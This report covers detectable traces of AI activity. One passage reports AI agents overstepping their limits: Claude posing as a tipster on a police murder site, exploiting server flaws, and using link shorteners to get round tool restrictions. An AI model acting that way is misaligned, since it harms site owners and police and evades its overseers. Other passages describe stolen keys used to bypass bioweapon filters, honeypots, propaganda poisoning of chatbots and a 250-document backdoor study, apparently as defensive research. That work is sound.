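The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Wikimedia thinks these may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, though heavy traffic from others could also have caused it. Some agents left notes about their tasks, but Wikimedia found no sign that they had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information.

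The outage happened almost five months before the report. Wikimedia has a security team and volunteers who check edits, but it looked for OpenAI's agents only after outsiders had found them elsewhere. It complained about the work the investigation took and asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. A small site without such staff would probably have noticed only a slowdown.

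### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). According to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), the model posed as a person who might have information about the case.

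The site's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police learned where the tip had come from when Anthropic told them on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

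The spam filter caught the tip, which also removed any reason to investigate it, because nobody looks up the sender of every message in a spam folder. A detective who had read the tip would have seen a message from a supposed member of the public, and a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. The sender's address could have helped only if it belonged to Anthropic or to a cloud company that was willing to cooperate.

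Outside researchers could not have found this case, because the tip was a single entry in a private inbox. They found the German wiki because the agents had posted thousands of times, reused phrases and left everything in public view. A site owner can detect a flood of strange messages without knowing anything about AI, but has nothing to compare a single plausible message with.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: submitting a sensitive form, using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites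 belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considers the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Strange traffic at a link shortener is not enough to identify the company behind the traffic. Volunteers had found OpenAI's agents using the shorteners at Vanderbilt and Toronto a month earlier, and Claude had also used shorteners. An investigator would need matching strings or an address that belongs to the company.

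Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the websites' own records. They can do so for the Philadelphia tip only because the police spoke about it publicly.

### Stolen access and decoys

Attackers leave traces too, particularly when they use a model at someone else's expense. Programs usually identify themselves to a provider with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to determine which account to charge. Anyone who obtains the key can use the account. The owner may notice an unexpected bill or a jump in usage, but a thief who adds only a little usage to a busy account can easily go unnoticed.

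The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that an outsider brought to light. In April 2026, someone who knew what was happening told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models for purposes outside their work. The access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but detection took much longer and depended on the tip.

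A honeypot lets researchers observe attackers without waiting for a tip. In one version, a researcher creates a cloud account with access to AI models, turns on logging and leaves the account's key where thieves look for keys, such as in public code. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so false alarms are rare, although companies that scan for leaked keys may test it. The log records which models the thief tries and what the prompts contain. If many unrelated conversations share the same hidden instructions, the thief is probably reselling access. If those instructions contain a jailbreak, the researcher can see what the resold service is meant to allow.

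Another version is a decoy server that imitates a model somebody has accidentally left open to the internet. It records who scans for such servers and what they send. If a scanner tries a random share $f$ of all internet addresses, the probability that it reaches at least one of $m$ decoys is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

A scanner that tries 1% of addresses has a 1% chance of reaching a single decoy, a 63% chance of reaching at least one of 100 decoys, and a 95% chance with 300. Defenders should spread the decoys over different networks, because many scanners work through one block of addresses at a time.

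The number of records a honeypot collects is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one scanner that visits 300 decoys every hour produces 7,200 records a day. Most scanners only check whether a server answers, and some belong to security companies. The addresses may also belong to rented or hijacked machines. Full prompts are much better evidence of what attackers want, but collecting them with a bait key means paying for the attacker's use of the model and possibly helping with something harmful. A spending limit and strict filters reduce both problems but make the bait less convincing.

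Honeypots could also help explain how cheap relays that resell closed models get their access. A researcher could buy access from a relay and send it a unique phrase. If the phrase then appears in the log of a bait key, the relay's requests are passing through stolen access. If it doesn't appear, the relay may still be using stolen keys, because thieves have many other keys to choose from.

### What only the provider can see

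A bait key reveals the traffic on one account, but many attackers spread their work over dozens of accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. A provider can connect the accounts through payment details, addresses, similar prompts or the times when they are active. Outsiders don't have this information. They may see the results, such as hundreds of near-identical posts, but usually can't tell whether these came from one person with many accounts or many people using the same template.

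OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 illustrate that outsiders' ability to find agents' messages depends on where the agents write them. Anyone could read the messages they left on DseWiki. Nolan reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents set up their message board on one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services. No outsider could have found it by searching the web.

A provider can have the records of an incident and still miss it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. It found these transcripts only because it was assembling material to share with METR.

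The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. An outsider can't repeat a search like this. The owners of the affected systems could in principle have found the incidents in their own logs, but each would have had to recognise an AI agent from a single break-in, with no list of names or phrases to look for.

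## Planted web content and chatbot citations as signs of data poisoning

People without access to a chatbot's provider can try to change its answers by publishing false pages for the model to learn from or find in a search. Outsiders can look for this kind of data poisoning in the chatbot's answers, the sources it cites and the web itself. The best-studied suspect is Pravda, a network of websites that copies Russian propaganda into many languages. Researchers agree that the network is huge but disagree about how much it has affected chatbots.

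### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A false page can enter a model during training. Developers collect pages from the web, filter them and train a model on what remains. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each contain about two billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council that investigates influence operations. A false claim that gets through the filters can affect a model's answers months later without being cited, and the provider can't remove it by blocking a website.

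The other route is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, and the harness adds text from the results to what the model reads. A false page can affect answers soon after someone publishes it. The effect ends when the provider blocks the site or the search engine stops returning it.

An observer can investigate where a chatbot got a false claim by asking it the same question with web search on and off. If the claim appears only with search on, the chatbot probably retrieved it. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, but there are other possible explanations.

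| Sign | Route | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot cites a propaganda site | Retrieval | It cites the site to refute it |
| The chatbot repeats a false claim with search off | Training | The model guessed, or the question suggested the answer |
| The model completes a planted article word for word | Training | Other sites carried the same text |
| Thousands of near-identical pages appear | Either | Ordinary spam, or propaganda meant for people |
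| Trusted sites link to the planted pages | Either | Writers found the pages in a search and didn't check them |

### How researchers found the Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government service that counters foreign information operations, described the network in February 2024. It had found five sites, aimed at European countries, that posted more than 150,000 articles in under three months. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites at 182 web addresses. Software produces all their articles by copying and translating material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. The software's mistakes help investigators recognise the sites. Many of them misspell BRICS, a group of countries that includes Russia, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

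DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) used domain and hosting records to work out when the network expanded, including 28 addresses that appeared between December 3, 2024 and January 8, 2025. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* adds that an analysis linked the websites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. Registration records became less useful when the network moved to addresses such as france.news-pravda.com, because these all share one registration. Investigators now have to watch the network continuously or search web archives to find out when a site began.

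### How much the network publishes, and for whom

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the Pravda network widely known in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. This figure appears to come from a projection by the American Sunlight Project, which counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites for 48 hours each in January and February 2025. It found an average of 213 per site and scaled this up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network.

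The projection is very uncertain. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the yearly estimate would fall to about 2 million. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

*Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda*, which quotes the Guardian, gives about 6,000 articles a day for 2024, or 2.2 million over the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. In *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, DFRLab counted 3.7 million articles over the network's history up to that point. Both totals make 3.6 million in 2024 alone unlikely. DFRLab's count comes from a public dashboard that updates every hour, so anyone can follow the volume without relying on projections.

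Few people read the sites. The American Sunlight Project reports that the network's US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The group concluded that the sites were probably intended for software, and it named the technique "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with material to influence language models.

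Few readers and poor design are weak evidence that the network is targeting chatbots, because an operator who wanted human readers could be bad at attracting them. The American Sunlight Project also considers that the network may be trying to reach people indirectly, through other sites that quote it. The group points out that the sites began in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. However, other researchers trace the wider operation to 2014, long before chatbots were a worthwhile target.

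There is better evidence that other propagandists have this aim. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites to influence search engines and chatbots. One German project was to have about 200,000 pages. The documents do not establish the intentions of Pravda's operator.

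Propagandists who mass-produce articles with language models sometimes accidentally leave their instructions to the model in the text. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used an AI model to search for these instructions and reports finding them on 50 of 84 websites, including the line "Talk About Putin Positively". A leftover instruction is strong evidence that a language model wrote the text, but it doesn't show whether the text was meant for people or machines.

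### Links from trusted sites

Links can help planted material reach chatbots through both search results and training data. Search engines treat a link as a sign of trust, and developers train models on the pages that contain the links. Observers can count these links easily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) used Wikipedia's public API to find 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

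About 79% of these links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages. They most often led to crimea-news.com, an early site in the network, so many editors may have thought they were citing a local news site. A link count also includes both endorsements and criticism. On X, for example, users who wrote corrections to misleading posts mostly cited Pravda to expose its claims.

In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how websites used links to the Pravda network. It found 919 sites that had linked to the network in a year and reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible. Only 3% properly explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation. Even a critical link can raise a page in search results, so these sites may have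 helped the network unintentionally.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. When it asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten repeated the claim as fact and cited Pravda articles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*.

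*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a very different result. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions on April 22, 2025, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, then coded the 416 answers by hand.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
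| Questions | False claims spread by Pravda | Five adapted from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five closely matching Pravda stories |
| Coding | Repeated, debunked or inconclusive | Supports the claim or not; cites Pravda or not |
| Answers that repeated false claims | 33% | 5% |
| Transparency | No full list of questions or coding rules | All materials public |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that NewsGuard classified 33.5% of answers as repeating the claim, 48.2% as debunking it and 18.2% as inconclusive. NewsGuard therefore counted debunking separately, but the second criticism is hard to assess because nobody can check how it treated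 borderline answers without its coding rules.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, and Copilot gave nearly all the citations of Pravda, so adding or removing one chatbot could change either result a great deal. The second test also took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and providers may have blocked some Pravda sites in the meantime.

Nor are 416 answers as informative as they sound, because they concern only 13 questions. If $n$ answers come in groups of $m$ per question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the effective sample size is

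$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Each question had 32 answers. If answers to the same question had an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 416 answers would be worth about 40 independent ones. The 95% range around the 5% result would then be roughly 1% to 17%, compared with 3% to 8% for 416 independent answers. Even 17% is well below 33%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in questions, chatbots, timing and coding probably explain it.

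### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the false answers they saw to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable material that poor sources dominate search results. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only a Pravda page, even if nobody planted the page for chatbots.

The researchers' main evidence is that Pravda appeared only in answers to narrow questions. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 20 were to their own closely matched questions and 14 were to NewsGuard's. None were to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used Pravda to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

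This pattern fits data voids, but it would also appear if someone had deliberately filled the voids, because a void makes the chatbot vulnerable to falsehoods on planted pages. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to be targeting voids. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill some voids even if it doesn't target them.

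The narrow questions also closely resembled Pravda's stories, and a search engine may have returned those pages because the words matched. In *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues describe a design that could test this. They give chatbots either original Pravda headlines or reworded ones, in a sceptical or a neutral form, with 500 manual tests and 10,000 automated ones. If the chatbots stop citing Pravda when the headlines are reworded, the matching words were responsible for the citations.

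A fuller experiment would compare false claims that Pravda has published with similar claims that the researchers invented and nobody has published. Half of each group would concern topics with reliable coverage and half would concern data voids. Let $r$ be the share of answers that repeat a claim. The effect of the published pages is then

$$\Delta_{\text{void}}=r_{\text{published, void}}-r_{\text{invented, void}}$$

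$$\Delta_{\text{covered}}=r_{\text{published, covered}}-r_{\text{invented, covered}}$$

If chatbots repeat Pravda's claims much more often than invented ones only on topics with little reliable coverage, planted pages matter in data voids but can't outweigh better sources. If the difference is also large on well-covered topics, the network can outweigh better sources. If chatbots repeat the invented claims just as often as Pravda's, they are guessing or agreeing with the question, and Pravda isn't the cause. Repeating the experiment with search off would test whether the claims reach chatbots through training data. The researchers could also publish accurate pages on some of the void topics and see whether the false answers stop.

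None of this would establish the operator's intentions. But it would show whether the pages change answers, which matters more to users.

Pravda's stories can be used in such tests because they have publication dates. In early February 2026, more than twenty of its sites carried an unsupported story about a call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). An observer who follows the dashboard can start asking chatbots about a new story within hours and record when they begin to cite it.

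### Audits in 2026

Newer audits disagree as much as the first two, largely because they ask different questions:

- Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them (InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026)).
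- NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).
- The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, commissioned a test on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71% (GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)).
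- A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. When they do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time (Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*).

The last two results can both be right. If $w$ is the share of users' questions that fall into a data void, the overall rate of false answers is

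$$r=w\,r_{\text{void}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose chatbots repeat propaganda in 70% of answers about data voids and 1% of other answers. The overall rate is then 1.7% if one question in a hundred is about a data void, and 7.9% if one in ten is. Only the providers know what users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated figures.

The wording of the questions also affects which sources chatbots cite. An ISD audit of 300 queries in five languages found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers. The share was almost a quarter for queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10% for neutral ones. A monitor tracking changes over time should keep the same mix of neutral and loaded questions, because a change in the mix could look like poisoning.

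Greene and Shapiro blame the higher figures in earlier audits mainly on small sets of questions and manual grading. Automated grading allows much larger tests, but models make mistakes as graders. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained people judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of flagged pages that support a narrative with the share of supporting pages that the model finds. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss 27% of the supporting pages, and 27% of its flags would be wrong. Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for endorsement.

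The same work found that a blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported a narrative, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Citations of Pravda are easy to count automatically, but a chatbot can repeat Pravda's claims while citing another site, and the count will miss this. Demos warns of propagandists exploiting this deliberately by placing false material on sites that look credible.

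### Planting a harmless false page

Researchers can test the retrieval route directly by publishing a false page. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used his own website to publish a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, but Claude was not.

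Germain's demonstration shows that a single page can be enough to change a chatbot's answers, without many pages repeating the claim or links from trusted sites. But he had created a data void, since nobody else had written about the subject. His success doesn't mean one page could change answers about the war in Ukraine, where a chatbot finds thousands of competing sources.

A few additions would turn such a stunt into a measurement. The researcher could invent ten harmless claims, ask chatbots about all of them to get a baseline, and then publish five chosen at random. If a chatbot later repeats all five published claims and none of the others, the probability of such a perfect split by chance is

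$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{1}{252}\approx0.4\%$$

Asking the chatbot about the planted claims every day would show how quickly they appear in its answers. After taking the pages down, the researcher could measure how long the claims last. If the chatbot still repeats a claim with search off, long after the page has gone, the claim may have entered a new model's training data. If search is on, the researcher would also have to rule out copies on other sites. Even harmless false pages can end up in a public archive, so the researcher should label them as a test once the experiment ends.

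### Looking for planted text in training data

Outsiders can search Common Crawl to check whether planted pages were available to developers. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is a tiny share of the archive, and developers don't train on everything in it.

To test whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times before the model's training data cutoff.

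The method can't yet reveal much about Pravda, because the network published most of its articles after that model's December 2023 cutoff. DFRLab's other results show that archive counts predict learning poorly. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tested. A failed completion doesn't rule out poisoning, because a model can learn a claim without memorising the wording. Even if the model completes the text, a chatbot built on it may not present the claim as true.

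Filtering explains part of the gap between archive and model. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they prepared web data for an open-weight European model. Their software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before, and dropped a document if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. A filter like this would remove many of Pravda's copies within one language, but not translations. The developers also blocked known propaganda sites but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then removed whole groups of documents on subjects such as war and geopolitics. These made up about 5% of the Russian total and probably included some accurate material.

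A model's token list is another clue. Developers typically build the list by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair. A long phrase gets its own token only if it is very common in the text they use. In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o's list, the Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai looked up its longest Chinese tokens and found mostly phrases from pornography and gambling spam. Anyone can repeat this check for free when a developer publishes the list.

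The spam tokens are good evidence that the text used to build the token list was polluted, but weaker evidence about the model's training data, because developers can use different text for each. In TildeOpen, English made up less than 5% of the text for the token list and about 20% of the training data. Developers may also clean the training data after building the list. The method also finds only phrases that are repeated many times, so propaganda in varied, ordinary sentences would leave no unusual token.

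### Why 250 documents can be enough

A poisoner may not need to plant a large, easily noticed volume of content. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could implant a backdoor in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents did not reliably have this effect. The largest model needed no more malicious documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

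DFRLab cites this result as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, which is true only in a narrow sense. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents, whereas many accurate pages contradict a false claim about Ukraine. Common Crawl contains 40,000 Pravda pages, 160 times the 250 documents in the experiment, but they cover thousands of different stories and don't all link the same phrase to the same response. The experiment also used a harmless backdoor and models much smaller than today's best.

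The small number matters more to an outside monitor than these limits do. At its peak rate, Pravda published 250 articles in about 16 minutes. Someone else could spread 250 articles over dozens of ordinary websites across a year without making any count of new pages, duplicates or links look unusual. The chatbot would cite nothing and would answer normally unless a question contained the trigger.

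## Word frequencies in published text as a delayed trace of models

When people publish papers and web pages that a chatbot wrote or edited, the words it overuses become more common across a whole field. An observer can measure this using only an archive of dated text. In principle, a sudden shift in word use could also reveal a change in the models behind the text.

### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word, then compared its share in 2024 with the share that earlier years would predict. They based the prediction on 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected the 2023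 figures. With $p$ as the share of a year's abstracts that contain the word, the expected share is

$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0)$$

A word that appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 has an expected share of 13% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 share as the expected share instead of projecting a further fall, which makes the result more cautious. The excess is the observed share minus the expected one, $p_{2024}-q_{2024}$.

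For the word "potential", the excess was 5.2 percentage points. If nothing else made the word more common, AI must have written or edited at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain "potential", and others would have contained it anyway. Rare words have a small excess in percentage points, but their relative increase can be very large. For example, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

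Kobak and colleagues raised the minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two to estimate that AI helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. For comparison, four words about COVID-19 had a combined excess of 6.9 points in 2021. Nearly all of the pandemic's excess words were about its subject matter, but 379 of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, so a new research topic is unlikely to explain them.

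The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom, 20% for China and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. These differences may not reflect how much people use AI, because native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices.

### From a minimum to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed how to get closer to the true share. Let $\beta$ be the share of texts written with AI help, and $m$ the share of those texts that contain the word. The observed share is then a mixture of human and AI-assisted writing:

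$$p=(1-\beta)q+\beta m$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{p-q}{m-q}\ge\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

Nobody knows $m$, but it can't exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but setting $m$ to 1 gives a new minimum of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues calculated this minimum for word sets of different sizes and took the highest reliable result. If a set is so large that almost every AI-assisted text contains one of its words, $m$ is close to 1, and they treat the minimum as an estimate. In simulations, it was within two percentage points of the true value. Applied to 1.2 million biomedical papers, the method gave 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for December 2025. A paper counts toward the 89% whether AI edited one passage or wrote all of it.

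The estimate's accuracy depends on the prediction of what people would have written without AI, and that prediction now extends three years beyond the last reliable data. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied the same method to Korean. In one version, 94% of abstracts were predicted to contain a word from the set even without AI, and a one-point error in that figure changed the estimate by about three points. The 2026 estimate fell from 81% to 72% when Lee chose the size of the word set using different journals from those used for the measurement.

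### Excess without AI

Any year before ChatGPT's release can serve as a placebo test, because any excess in word use found there is a false alarm. Lee ran this test on Korean abstracts and found an excess of up to 2.2 percentage points for single words and 2.9 for sets of words. The simple excess was far higher in recent years, putting the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts at 7.8% in 2024, 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in the first eight months of 2026.

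The placebo results were this low only because Lee had cleaned the data. Changes in the mix of journals and in section headings had made some words look 30 times too common in a year before ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues also had to remove copyright notices and similar text from 286,744 abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that biomedical papers seemed to cover a narrower range of topics after 2022 largely because journals had standardised their formats. A changing mix of sources can also hide a real rise. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news in 26 languages but less common in Korean, which it attributed to the composition of the Korean data.

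The method can't identify individual AI-written texts. About a quarter of Korean abstracts from before 2023 contained at least one of Lee's 47 marker words for 2026, so a test based on those words would wrongly flag them. It would also miss most light editing, since only 26% to 35% of 2019 abstracts contained a marker word after models polished them, up from 24% before.

### The rise and decline of "delve"

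Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 words in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Most rose sharply after 2022, but 30 became less common in 2025:

| Share of articles containing | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
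| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. One explanation is that authors began to edit out the best-known words. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, too late to have started the decline, though some researchers had attributed it to that model.

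New models are a better explanation for why the words stayed rare. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, concluded that the 2024 peak came from a single generation of models. Lee's experiments support this. When GPT-4o mini wrote Korean abstracts, 90% contained at least one of six words typical of 2024, compared with 22–32% of those by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Both explanations can be right, and neither implies that people used AI less. A detector that relies on the words of 2024 will undercount AI text from 2026.

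People may also pick up AI-associated words and use them without AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in these words in unscripted podcasts, but no consistent change in their synonyms. This could explain part of the rise in papers, but probably not most of it, because the words tend to appear together. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59.3% of biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. Some of that increase was inevitable once "underscore" became common, but the correlation between the two words also rose, from 0.02 to 0.31, as one would expect if people had used models on whole papers.

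The variety of words in a text might remain a useful measure for longer than any list of particular words. Korean abstracts contained about 87 different words on average until 2023 and 98 in 2026, with almost no change in length, and the CHI study also found a wider vocabulary. But Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant break in the variety of words in 2.5 million full papers up to 2025.

### AI text on web pages

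The newest large measurement of AI writing on the web uses a trained detector instead of a word list. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

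The 10% figure is fairly solid. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives probably account for only about one of the ten percentage points. The 35% is less certain because, as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, only 10–15% of pages carried a publication date, and these are not a random sample. At most 1,500 pages in the July sample could have contributed to that figure. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for new websites, using the Internet Archive.

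A fixed word list also tracks the amount of AI text poorly in Pew's data. Pew's list of 27 words and phrases includes "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry".

| First half of | .com pages with signs of AI | Listed words per 10,000 | Em dashes per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6% | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 5.5% | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 26.0 | 11.2 |

From 2024 to 2026 the share of AI pages more than doubled, but the frequency of the listed words barely changed. Someone watching only those words would have concluded that AI writing had stopped spreading in 2024. Em dash use, by contrast, stayed level until 2025 and then nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the first column covers all .com pages, while the others cover only pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

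### Word counts as an alarm

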